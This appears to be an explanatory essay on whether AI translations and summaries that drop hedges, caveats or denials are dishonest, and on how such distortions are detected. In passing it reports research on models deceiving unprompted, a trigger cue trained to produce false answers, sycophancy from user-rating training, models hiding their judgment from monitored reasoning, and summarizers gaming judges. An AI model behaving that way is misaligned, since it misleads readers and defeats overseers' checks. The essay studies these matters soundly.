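AI researchers often define honesty narrowly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs. They distinguish this from truthfulness, which depends on whether the system's answers are true. By this definition, an incompetent translator is honest as long as the translator believes the translation is accurate.

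### The argument for calling it a failure of honesty

The case for a broader view can be set out in four steps.

1. To give someone a rendering is to assert what its source contains.
2. A model that writes a rendering has the source in its input.
3. Honesty rules out creating a false impression by omission or emphasis, as well as by false statements.
4. Therefore, a distortion that the model could have avoided or disclosed is a failure of honesty.

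A translation model chooses words, and that choice can turn a "might" into a "will". This makes it different from a photocopier, which nobody accuses of asserting anything. People also expect a channel to change nothing, so an unfaithful rendering would be a failure even if the model were only a channel for what other people wrote. Someone who sees the model that way still has a point, because the assertion may belong to someone else. A company that puts a "translate" button next to a message tells its users, in effect, that the result will match the original, and the company can be held to that whatever we think of the model.

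A more serious objection is that a model has no beliefs or intentions and so cannot be dishonest. Having the source in the input does not settle this, since the model may not use it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, avoid the problem by following an earlier survey and counting outputs as deceptive if they systematically cause or maintain false beliefs in the people who receive them. This makes deception much easier to identify, since nobody has to find out what the model believes, but it also makes the word much weaker. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too low would meet this definition, though we would call it faulty rather than deceptive.

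Another response is to ask the model what it believes. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models rate each of their answers on *belief*, how likely the answer was to be correct, and *commitment*, how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. In a sincere speaker the two usually go together. When the researchers asked for false answers, reported belief fell more than commitment did. Some models also gave deceptive answers without being asked to. In scenarios with conflicting incentives, another model that checked the reasoning and answers flagged 11% to 57% of the answers as deceptive, depending on which model had written them. The low belief tended to persist when a model judged the same answer in a new conversation without the original instructions.

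A model would show a similar gap in a rendering if it rated "the report states that the ministry will postpone the vote" as probably false but rated its own summary containing that claim as easy to defend. It would then resemble a dishonest summarizer more than a confused one. The experiment did not cover summaries or translations, however, and Asad and colleagues caution that a model's self-reports do not directly establish an internal belief. Training can also remove the gap. Some models trained to answer falsely whenever an irrelevant cue appeared, such as a morning timestamp, reported high belief in their false answers.

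So this objection works against the claim that every distortion is a lie, but less well against the four-step argument, which only requires that the model, or the system around it, was able to avoid or disclose the distortion. "Able" is vague here. Belem and colleagues reduced distortions just by telling models to preserve the original level of certainty, so the models could evidently have avoided some of those they produced without that instruction. It is much less clear whether they could have avoided the rest.

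A translator who misreads a rare verb form has made an honest mistake, which shows nothing bad about their character. But while incompetence excuses the error, it doesn't excuse hiding the incompetence. Someone who takes on a translation from Turkish without telling the client that they don't know Turkish has misled the client before writing a word, and the client could complain about that even if the translation happened to be correct.

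The third step seems to make every summary dishonest, since every summary omits something. The problem extends beyond summaries, because almost any message will give some reader a wrong idea, and a capable enough model could predict many of these misunderstandings. If foreseeing a false impression were enough for dishonesty, almost nothing anyone said would be honest. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, offers a more workable standard. It defines lying by omission as deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Under this standard, a summary can leave out which floor the embassy is on but not the ministry's denial.

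Decision flips make this standard partly testable. In some of the financial filings that Lee and colleagues studied, restoring omitted context reversed the flip, so the missing context was clearly material to the model making the decision. Emphasis is harder to judge this way. If a summary includes the denial but puts it at the end, where the embassy also put it, the reader can hardly complain. If it opens with the denial and a hurried reader stops there, the summarizer has withheld nothing, but the effect may be the same as an omission. Reasonable people will disagree about how much of that is the reader's fault.

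The last objection is that calling these errors dishonesty makes the word less informative. If a lost past tense counts as dishonesty, readers can't tell from a headline about "dishonest AI" whether a model dropped a qualifier or hid a failed safety test from its supervisors. Shi and colleagues' definition covers both cases, but they give practical reasons for keeping them apart. Misleading outputs that arise as side effects of training need different training signals, while a system that misleads people in pursuit of a goal needs limits on its objectives and ways to detect that its goals have diverged from what people want.

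But defining honesty narrowly has drawbacks too. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading outputs. All of them tested for fabrication, only nine tested for omission, and three touched on statements that are technically true but misleading. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the difficulty of testing for anything but fabrication. If researchers treat honesty as the absence of false sentences, they have less reason to develop the harder tests.

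These objections limit the argument but don't defeat it. It still shows that a rendering can fail a standard of honest reporting, which we can judge by comparing the rendering with its source. To conclude that the model is dishonest, we would also need evidence about how the distortion came about. Similarly, under the interpreters' code, dropping a "maybe" breaches a duty whatever the interpreter's motives, though the motives determine how serious the breach is.

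### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's document also puts its rule against lying and the rule most relevant to translation in different chapters. The first is in the chapter on honesty and transparency, and the second is in a chapter called "Do the best work". Under the second rule, a model asked to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, should not change anything it wasn't asked to change. OpenAI thus seems to regard a translation that alters its source mainly as bad work.

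The document illustrates the rule with a computer program that contains an apparent bug. If a developer asks the model to add type labels and return only the code, the model should leave the bug in place. If a user makes the same request in a chat, the model should still leave it in place but point it out. By analogy, a translator should leave an official's wrong date as it is and, where there is room for a note, mention that it looks wrong. This fits the account of what a translator asserts, because the date in the translation is still the official's claim, and the translator is responsible for the claim in the note.

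Summaries don't fit this rule well, since shortening a text changes it everywhere. They fall under the general rules on accuracy and lying. Under OpenAI's definition, a model lies only if it makes an "intentionally untrue" statement or "deliberately" withholds something. Accidentally dropping a hedge therefore counts as an error and not a lie, however much damage it does.

The document's guidance on uncertainty lists reasons why a model might be unsure of its own answer, such as outdated information, an ambiguous request or an unpredictable future, but it omits doubts expressed in a source. Its rule of thumb would extend easily to them, though. A model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and a decision maker needs the officials' "might" for that reason.

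It matters in practice whether a caveat comes from the model or from its source. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats. That is an improvement if the caveats are the model's own disclaimers. It would be harmful if a model learned from the same training to cut a source's caveats, though nothing in the notes suggests that this happened.

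OpenAI treats the document as a target and does not claim that its models fully meet it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six of its models with 596 short prompts. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, scored each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts cover 225 points, with fewer than three prompts per point on average, so the totals provide almost no evidence of how often these models follow the rule on translation.

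The text described here dates from October 2025. OpenAI's August 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which is relevant to models that translate languages they handle poorly.

### The "honesty bug"

A much narrower standard comes from software testing. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose that developers test for dishonesty as they test for other defects. They define an *honesty bug* as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at the time it makes the claim, in a situation that requires faithful communication. In their notation,

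$$\mathrm{HB}(x,y,j)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F(x)=1 \text{ and } S(j_p,p)\neq S(y,p) \text{ for some } p,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the task and its context, $y$ is the output, and $F(x)=1$ means that the task requires faithful communication. The model's judgment about a proposition $p$ when it makes its final claim is $j_p$. The function $S$ is 1 for a judgment or output that affirms $p$ and 0 for one that denies it. Propositions on which the judgment or the output takes no definite position don't count.

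Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that two officials raised the possibility of a delay and that the ministry denied it, but its summary reads, "According to the ministry, it might postpone the vote." Let $p$ be the proposition that the embassy report attributes the possibility to the ministry. This is an honesty bug because the model judged $p$ to be false, so $S(j_p,p)=0$, but affirmed it in the summary, so $S(y,p)=1$.

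Without the model's reasoning, the verdict is "inconclusive", even with the report and the summary side by side. Hollinsworth and colleagues would accept the report as enough evidence of what the model believed. Xiao, Wu and colleagues would not, because a model that sincerely misread the report would have produced the same summary. They allow testers to question the model afterwards, but testers must then justify treating its answer as evidence of what it believed when it wrote the summary.

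The definition excludes omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence. It therefore doesn't cover the missing denial, most emphasis shifts or the change from "might" to "will", which are some of the most common faults in summaries. Xiao, Wu and colleagues exclude them because a tester needs to know exactly which claim conflicts with which judgment. They don't argue that leaving out a caveat is honest. The definition would cause a problem if a company reported that its summarizer had no honesty bugs and customers took this to mean that it didn't mislead them.

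### A scale from hallucination to scheming

Shi and colleagues go to the other extreme and put nearly every kind of misleading output into one scheme. It sorts outputs by what they mislead people about, such as the world, the model's confidence or the origin of a claim, and by how they mislead. *Fabrication* produces false content, *omission* leaves out relevant truths, and *pragmatic distortion* misleads through framing or emphasis while being technically true. The scheme lists misleading summaries and selective evidence under pragmatic distortion.

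It also places each output on a scale from *behavioral* to *strategic* deception. At the behavioral end, the output is a side effect of training. To call an output strategic, a researcher needs evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chose the output for this reason. Shi and colleagues show how the same sentence can belong at either end with the example of a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves.

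Most of the distortions described so far would fall at the behavioral end. The scheme is useful for organizing research, because a test designed for one kind of distortion can reveal gaps in the testing of others. It is less useful for assigning blame, because "behavioral deception" covers both a habit of flattering readers and a habit of mistranslating one verb ending, which seem to have little in common.

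### Five cases

The table applies the three standards to five cases in which a model produces a distorted or simplified rendering.

| Case | OpenAI | Xiao, Wu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers a caveat and drops it to please the reader | Lie by omission | No honesty bug, if no remaining claim conflicts with the model's judgment | Deception by omission, possibly strategic |
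| Never checks the rendering against the source | Error, but not a lie | No honesty bug, if the model has no conflicting judgment | Behavioral deception, if the errors are systematic |
| Lacks the language and doesn't disclose it | Failure to be open about its abilities | No honesty bug, if the model judges its translation correct | Behavioral deception about its abilities |
| Softens bad news because its operator said to | Can be permitted if the instruction is explicit | Depends on whether the task requires faithful communication | Deception, if readers come away with false beliefs |
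| Simplifies because the user asked | Permitted | No honesty bug | Deception only if the simplification systematically misleads |

**Dropping a caveat to please.** Suppose a patient asks a model to summarize a drug trial. The model's reasoning mentions that the trial lasted only 26 weeks and that the patient is hoping for good news, and its summary leaves out the duration. This is the clearest case of dishonesty of the five, but the honesty bug definition doesn't cover it because the summary contains no false claim. The definition could cover it if the model had written that the trial showed long-term safety. That distinction is odd because the patient ends up with the same false belief either way, much as in Saul's peanut oil example.

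For developers, the lesson is that training on user ratings can reward unfaithful renderings. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily, although OpenAI's rules discouraged this. OpenAI attributed the change partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are especially risky for renderings because readers who have not seen the source can't tell when a caveat is missing, and may give a thumbs-up to a summary that is more cheerful without it.

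**Never checking.** Ordinary text generation includes no such check, so this case covers any rendering for which nobody has added one. It somewhat resembles both Frankfurt's indifference to the truth and negligence, though both descriptions fit the company better than the model. A company is at least careless about what its customers will believe if it knows how often its summaries drop hedges, could add a check at modest cost, and sells the product without one.

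The verdict changes if the output states that the model compared the summary with the original. That is an explicit claim about the model's own actions, and if the model's reasoning showed that it knew it had made no comparison, it would have an honesty bug. Developers who can't build in a check should therefore at least make sure that their product doesn't claim one. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" warns readers that errors are possible, but it doesn't show them which sentences to check.

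**Lacking the language.** The obvious remedy here is for the model to disclose its limits. OpenAI asks its models to be open about their knowledge, confidence and abilities, and ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident one. But a model can disclose only the limits it recognizes. A weak translator of Turkish may produce fluent English and rate it highly because it doesn't know enough Turkish to notice its mistakes. Its claim would then match its judgment, so testing for honesty bugs would find nothing, and the developer would have to test translations into and out of Turkish to discover the weakness.

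Training on human feedback will not necessarily solve this either. Friedl and colleagues study how to train a system to report its beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would judge to be true. During training, such a system gives the same answers as an honest one and so earns the same reward. Their answers differ only later, when the evaluators would be wrong.

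An evaluator who reads no Turkish can't tell what a Turkish text means, so they can mainly reward a translation for good English. Bilingual evaluators give far better feedback, but a model trained on it may still have learned to satisfy the evaluator, and it could mistranslate a dialect or a legal term that the evaluator would also misread. The theorem rules out certainty, but developers can still make honest behavior much more likely. They may also use evidence from inside the model, which the theorem excludes because its condition covers only behavior.

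**Softening bad news.** An operator, the company that builds a product on a model, can give the model standing instructions that users don't see. A clinic might instruct a model to summarize scan results for patients in reassuring terms. A gentle tone is no problem, but the summary's honesty is in dispute once it changes "a mass that may be cancer" to "an area the doctors would like to look at again".

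OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that an operator or user can override only explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hints in the context should not change such defaults. An instruction to keep patients happy would therefore not justify hiding the word "cancer", though an explicit instruction to leave the word out might. OpenAI warns that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies, which would make the operator responsible. It also promises not to give ChatGPT hidden instructions that intentionally compromise objectivity, but that promise does not cover a clinic's app.

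The honesty bug definition can't be applied here until someone decides whether $F(x)$ is 1 or 0. Xiao, Wu and colleagues use the party game Werewolf as an example of a task that doesn't require faithful communication, since players expect each other to lie about their roles. The patients don't expect to be lied to. But under the proposed procedure, engineers specify when a system has to report faithfully, so the clinic's engineers could exempt the sentence that the patient most needs to be accurate.

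Once the clinic decides what the text should lead patients to think, it becomes the text's principal in Goffman's sense. Presenting the text as a summary of the radiologist's report then gives patients a false idea of whose message it is. A note that the clinic has adapted the report for patients would correct that, but it would not make a misleading description of the scan acceptable. An operator who takes honesty toward patients seriously would do better to tell the AI to keep the finding and its likelihood intact and soften only the wording around them.

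**Simplifying on request.** A teacher can tell students that electrons orbit the nucleus like planets, as a first step toward a more accurate model, without deceiving them. The same sentence would be deception if the teacher used it to manipulate them, even though they would form the same false belief. Consent matters as well as purpose, and someone who asks for a summary that a ten-year-old can follow has agreed to lose technical detail.

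A reader who asks for simple language hasn't agreed to lose the word "might", which is no harder to read than "will". A model that turned "the shadow may be an infection" into "you have an infection" would have changed the finding. OpenAI's requirement to follow the spirit of a request as well as its wording supports the same conclusion. The agreement also covers only the reader who made it. If that reader forwards the simplified version to a colleague, the colleague may take it for an ordinary summary. A short label saying that the text has been simplified prevents this.

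### What each standard would require of developers

The three standards would require different work from developers. Testing for honesty bugs requires access to a model's original reasoning. Xiao, Wu and colleagues don't accept a provider's summary of that reasoning, or an explanation produced afterwards, as direct evidence. Outside testers of commercial systems often can't get the original. Developers who have it should avoid training the model directly against what it reveals, because the model may learn to leave its judgment out of its reasoning while still making the false claim. Testers would then detect fewer bugs even though the model was no more honest.

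OpenAI's approach is to train models to follow a broad set of rules and then measure whether they do. For translations and summaries, this would mean adding many more tests that give the evaluator both the source and the output and count a missing caveat as a failure. Because the definition of lying depends on intention, a developer could count these failures as inaccuracies without deciding which were deliberate.

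Shi and colleagues' broad definition is the most demanding of the three standards. They recommend that anyone who tests factual claims also consider testing whether the model reports all the relevant facts and whether its framing misleads. A developer of a summarizer would have to specify what a good summary of each test document contains, and for which reader. That takes a lot of work, and careful people will sometimes disagree about what the summary should contain. This definition is also the only one of the three that would count the missing denial in the embassy report as deception without proof that the model left it out on purpose.

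## How can distortions be detected?

A careful reader can detect distortions by comparing a translation or summary with its source, but hospitals and news services produce too many for people to reread, so researchers have built automatic checks. Most of these look for content that the source doesn't support, and fewer look for omissions, such as a missing denial.

### Entailment models

An *entailment model* automates the entailment test. It is usually a fairly small language model trained on pairs of short texts that people have labeled. Given a premise and a hypothesis, it estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither ("neutral"). *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) explains that developers check a summary by using the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

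When Falke and colleagues first tried this in 2019, models trained on the standard labeled pairs did poorly. One difficulty is length, since a news article is much longer than the premises in the training data. A method called SummaC, which Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, describe briefly, therefore works with single sentences. In its simplest form, this approach compares each summary sentence $s$ with every sentence $d$ in the source $D$ and keeps the best match:

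$$\text{score}(s)=\max_{d\in D}P(d\text{ entails }s).$$

A summary sentence that correctly combines facts from two source sentences can get a low score, because neither of them entails it alone.

Suppose a summary of the embassy report changes "might" to "will". The report neither entails nor contradicts the stronger claim, so the correct label is "neutral". A checker that flags only contradictions will therefore miss most lost hedges. It is better to flag every claim that the source does not entail, though this also flags harmless additions.

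### Asking questions of both texts

Another method, QAGS from 2020, has a model write questions based on the summary and then answer each one twice, once from the summary and once from the source. A mismatch between the answers suggests a distortion. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) includes QAGS in its survey of earlier work.

Comparing answers to the same question from the summary and the source works well for detecting a wrong speaker, but less well for a lost hedge. If the summary wrongly credits the ministry with raising the possibility of a delay, the question "Who raised the possibility?" has the answer "the ministry" in the summary and "two officials" in the source. But "What will the ministry postpone if the talks fail?" has the answer "the vote" in both texts, so the summary passes even though the hedge is missing. Only a question about how certain the delay is would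 expose the change, and a program that builds questions around names, dates and objects may never generate one.

Questions based on the summary also cannot reveal that the denial is missing, since nothing in the summary prompts anyone to ask about it. Writing the questions from the source solves this problem, but someone then has to decide which parts of the source to ask about.

### Support and coverage

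A sentence can be partly right, so many detectors split the summary into single claims and check each one. *HalluScan* (2026) has an LLM judge do both steps and then computes the share of claims that the judge considers supported. This *support score* needs a counterpart for omissions, the *coverage score*:

$$\text{support}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims in the summary}},\qquad
\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{key source points kept}}{\text{all key source points}}.$$

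The summary "According to two officials, the ministry might postpone the vote if the talks fail" makes three claims: a delay is possible, it depends on the talks, and two officials are the source. The embassy report supports all three, so the support score is 3/3, or 100%. The summary omits the report's fourth key point, the ministry's denial, so coverage is 3/4, or 75%.

The two scores tend to move in opposite directions. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that longer summaries got lower faithfulness scores, so a developer who rewards support alone will favor very short ones. *TrueBrief* averages support with a score for completeness. The embassy summary would get 87.5% on such an average, a high score for a text that hides the dispute from an ambassador about to meet the minister. Coverage also treats all key points as equal unless someone gives them weights, so dropping the condition about the talks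 instead of the denial would have produced the same 75%.

Support scores also depend on how finely the program splits the text. Consider the sentence "According to two officials, the ministry will postpone the vote if the talks fail; the ministry denies this." If the program splits it into two claims, what the officials said and what the ministry said, the sentence scores 50%, because the first claim is wrong. If the program splits it into five (there were two officials, they spoke about the vote, the delay depends on the talks, the delay is certain if they fail, and the ministry denies it), it scores 80%, because only one claim is wrong. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn that scores based on different splitting rules are therefore not interchangeable.

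Splitting a summary into claims can also remove the error. Suppose a summary says "According to the ministry, it might postpone the vote", but the ministry is the wrong speaker. If a program reduces this to "the vote might be postponed", the claim passes and the misattribution is missed. A claim about what somebody said should therefore name the speaker. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for labeling errors in summaries of conversations, labels the two forms of misattribution separately, using "speaker misattribution" for swapped speakers and "viewpoint distortion" for summaries that present what a speaker said as fact.

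### Checklists for LLM judges

The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to give it both texts and ask whether the summary is faithful. A checklist makes the judge consider particular faults. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had an LLM write 30 questions about summaries, in five groups of six. One group concerns certainty. Its questions cover whether the summary

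- presents a tentative or conditional claim as definite;
- adds confident or precise wording, such as "proves" or "exactly", that the source doesn't justify;
- keeps likelihoods at the level the source gave them, such as "likely" or "possible";
- omits hedges such as "may", "suggests" or "appears to";
- keeps claims tied to the people or studies behind them, without implying a wider consensus;
- turns a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact.

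The judge scores the summary from 1 to 10 on each of the 30 questions. A program averages the scores within each of the five groups. A small neural network, trained on English examples labeled by people, then turns the five averages into a verdict.

Changing "might" to "will" should affect the answers to several of these questions. But most of them concern overstatement, so if a summary weakened the officials' "might" to "there is a remote chance", only the question about likelihoods would clearly apply. Other groups include questions about statements attributed to the wrong speaker and about the omission of a critical qualification. A judge could apply the questions about omission to the missing denial.

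Sheth and colleagues tested the method on summaries of BBC news articles in eight languages besides English. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector flags and the share of faithful ones that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. With a large Qwen model as the judge, the checklist averaged 74.9%, compared with 70.1% for a plain request. It reached 85.5% in Spanish and 82.4% in French but only 64.7% in Amharic. In Burmese it scored 67.7%, below the plain request's 70.2%. These results are for faithfulness as a whole, so they don't show how often the judge detected that a summary had dropped a "may".

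Belem and colleagues tested more directly whether lost hedges can be detected. Earlier researchers had trained small models to rate how certain a single text sounds, so that the source's rating can be subtracted from the rewrite's. When Belem and colleagues tried such models on sentences whose certainty they had deliberately changed, the models rated nearly everything as highly certain and often missed the change. Their LLM judge is given both texts at once. It lists the signs of certainty in each, chooses the more certain text, and then repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order. If the two answers differ, the pair counts as a tie.

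The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. Both figures are low, so the judge is better suited to comparing systems over hundreds of sentences than to settling a dispute about a single sentence.

### Checking translations

The most detailed way to check a translation is to have a bilingual expert mark every error. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the expert highlights the faulty words and gives each error a type, such as mistranslation or omission, and a severity. The standard formula then adds up penalty points:

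$$\text{penalty}=5\times\text{major errors}+1\times\text{minor errors}+0.1\times\text{punctuation errors}.$$

A lost "might" adds five penalty points if the annotator considers it major, as many as five slightly awkward phrases, and one point if the annotator considers it minor. A low total can therefore hide the error that matters most to a decision maker, who would learn more from the list of errors than from the sum.

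Even trained annotators often mark different errors. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent annotations of the same translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 when none of two annotators' marks match to 1 when all of them do. Human annotators scored 0.51 when any overlap in the marked words counted as a match, and only 0.36 for omissions. The best of four LLMs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.30 against the human annotators on omissions, and the other three scored between 0.06 and 0.15. The LLMs had particular trouble with minor errors, so they may miss changed hedges, which an annotator may well class as minor.

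*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from LLMs. Three professional linguists independently annotated 600 translations from English into Russian, and the third linguist's annotations were compared with those of each of the other two, which served as the reference. The third linguist marked 65% of the severe errors the others found. The best system, which merges the findings of three different LLMs, marked 82%, and was also slightly more accurate than the linguist when it marked an error as severe.

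The choice of model explains only part of the difference between the two studies. GPT-5.4 found 45% of the severe errors with a widely used older prompt and 75% with the instructions and worked examples of Popov and colleagues. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. The detector did slightly worse with examples from a public translation competition than with none, probably because the competition's annotators had missed many errors. They had marked only 27% of the severe errors that the linguists found in the test translations. The 82% may be somewhat too high, because the team seems to have compared designs on the same translations it used for the final test.

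*Quality estimation* takes fewer resources. A model trained on human ratings reads the source and the translation and predicts a quality score, without a reference translation. Some models also highlight suspect words, but one of these, xCOMET-XXL, found only a third of the severe errors in the Russian test. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) used xCOMET alongside an LLM that labeled individual errors in translated test questions. The scores indicated which translations were weak, and the labels showed that the main problem was wrong meaning, not clumsy style. Changing a single word in a long, otherwise good sentence may hardly affect the score.

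A reader who doesn't know the other language can try *back-translation*, which means translating the result back and comparing it with the original. This exposes many errors but can hide others. Suppose an embassy report contains "The ministry may postpone the vote", meaning that it might, and the German version is *Das Ministerium darf die Abstimmung verschieben*, which means that it is allowed to. Translated back, *darf* can become "may" again, so the English sentences match despite the error. Idioms can cause the same problem, because an idiom translated word for word can be nonsense in German but become good English again when translated back the same way.

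Back-translation also raises false alarms. A correct German translation that uses *könnte* might come back as "could" when the source used a different word, and any error in the second translation will look like an error in the first.

Checkers can avoid a second translation by asking the same questions about the source and the translation. A person or a model answers from each text separately, and a bilingual checker compares the answers. For the German sentence, they could ask whether the delay is certain, possible or merely permitted, and for a translation from Turkish, whether the speaker witnessed the event. Whoever answers from the translation must not see the source, or they may fill in what the translation lost. The method resembles a test for decision flips but uses several small factual questions instead of one decision, and it reveals only the errors that somebody thought to ask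 about.

The table shows what each method can detect in the embassy report if it works as designed.

| Method | "Will" instead of "might" | Ministry credited with the officials' claim | Denial left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Yes, if "neutral" counts as a fault | Yes | No |
| Questions written from the summary | Only with a question about certainty | Yes | No |
| Questions written from the source | Only with a question about certainty | Yes | Yes, if a question covers it |
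| Support score | Yes, if the claims keep their hedges | Yes, if the claims keep their speakers | No |
| Coverage score | Only if the hedge is part of a key point | Only if the speaker is part of a key point | Yes, if the denial is a key point |
| LLM judge with a checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a question about omissions |
| Direct comparison of certainty | Yes | No | No |
| MQM annotation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
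| Quality estimation | Lower score, often without a reason | Lower score, often without a reason | Lower score, often without a reason |
| Back-translation | Usually | Usually | Yes |

### How accurate are the detectors?

In 2024, detectors looked close to useless on difficult cases. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues collected 660 summaries by ten LLMs, deliberately choosing ones on which popular detectors disagreed, and had experts mark the unfaithful passages. The 12 detectors they tested had balanced accuracies between 45 and 58%, with GPT-4 Turbo the highest. Low scores were to be expected, because when detectors disagree, some of them must be wrong. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors work on ordinary summaries.

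A year later, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, reused many of the FaithBench articles with a wider mix of summaries and stricter definitions. After they excluded disputable sentences, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80.0%. It found 68% of the unfaithful sentences, and 61% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. Access to web pages that the annotators had saved raised its balanced accuracy slightly, to 81.4%.

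The newest results, from October 2026, are only slightly higher. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and five *decision models*, which return a verdict and a probability without writing any text. Each detector judged whether 2,675 LLM responses, including summaries, contained anything that their sources contradicted or didn't support. Three of the six detectors each scored about 82.6%, but they made different mistakes.

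| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful responses missed | Faithful responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% |

A hospital that wants to find nearly every error would prefer GPT-6 Sol, and a news site that can't tolerate many false alarms would prefer Perplexity Decider. Liu and colleagues also combined decision models, using a second one when the best one had low confidence. The combination reached 84.6%, at a small fraction of the cost of GPT-6 Sol. The responses came from a dataset published in 2024, so they contain the errors of older LLMs. The subtler errors of current LLMs may be harder to find.

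The 2025 and 2026 tests used different texts and counted different units, so their similar results don't show that progress has stopped. Belikova and Rykov scored the same detector output against annotations that marked the error by character, word, name or whole sentence, and the score ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. A detector's accuracy describes its performance on a particular test, so a buyer would learn more from a trial on a few hundred of their own documents.

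### When people disagree

People disagree about how to label some sentences. Bao and colleagues marked these cases "questionable", meaning that the verdict may depend on who is judging. Their annotators agreed fairly well on clear cases, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but the score fell to 0.58 when questionable cases had their own category. Before the annotators discussed their answers, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, because even experienced people overlooked errors.

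Ding and colleagues tried to define this gray zone more precisely. They call a sentence *out-dependent* if the source alone doesn't entail it but the source plus outside knowledge does. In one example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won six green jackets, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call this faithful because the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but a reader who doesn't know the custom can't find the claim in the article. Ding and colleagues call a sentence *ambiguous* if it is faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. For example, a summary of an article about a chemical plant mentions relocation "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", which is correct if 2007 is the year of the protests and unsupported if it is the year of the move.

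Of the 2,044 sentences they labeled, 76% were faithful, about 14% unfaithful, 8% out-dependent, and fewer than 1% ambiguous. Whether an out-dependent sentence is a fault depends on how much outside knowledge a summary may use. A developer can settle most of these cases with a rule. An intelligence service might count every such sentence as a fault, while a sports site might accept them all. The detectors rarely recognized out-dependent sentences and mostly labeled them faithful, so the intelligence service couldn't rely on the detectors to enforce its rule.

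Other disagreements come from mistakes in the labels. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues suspected that human annotators don't apply this rule and instead accept summaries that are mostly right. They had five LLMs judge each sentence separately in four collections where people had labeled each summary as a whole. In two collections, whichever LLM was used, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the worst verdict. The other two gave mixed results. The researchers then reread 78 sentences that all five LLMs had flagged in summaries labeled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

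Atasoy and colleagues also reexamined 141 summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original human label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the human label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. But the reviewers, two of the researchers themselves, could read the models' explanations before deciding, and a fluent explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. The result would be more convincing if the reviewers had not seen those explanations.

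These errors make some published accuracies too low and others too high. A detector loses points when it correctly flags a fault the annotators missed, and gains points when it misses the fault too. A developer who uses such labels to choose a detector may pick one that misses the same kinds of fault, and a summarizer trained on the labels may produce them.

### Biases of LLM judges

LLM judges have faults of their own. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small LLMs choose between a human-written summary and an LLM's summary of the same article. Both summaries were about 100 words long, and each judge saw the pair in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary. In all but one judge, the preference for the LLM's summary grew stronger as its wording differed more from the human one. When the two summaries were similar, many judges picked whichever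 came first or second.

Some of the preference for LLM summaries may be justified. Zhang and colleagues note that one of the two datasets, which consists of summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, is known to contain website boilerplate. The judges also had to pick the "best" summary, which depends on style as well as faithfulness. The experiment included no leading models, so it doesn't show how strong the bias is in the judges that researchers now use.

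Earlier studies that Fang and colleagues cite found that LLM judges also tend to prefer longer answers and answers from their own model, can overlook factual errors, and can score a text higher when a word such as "informative" is inserted. A summarizer trained to score well with such a judge could learn to exploit these weaknesses.

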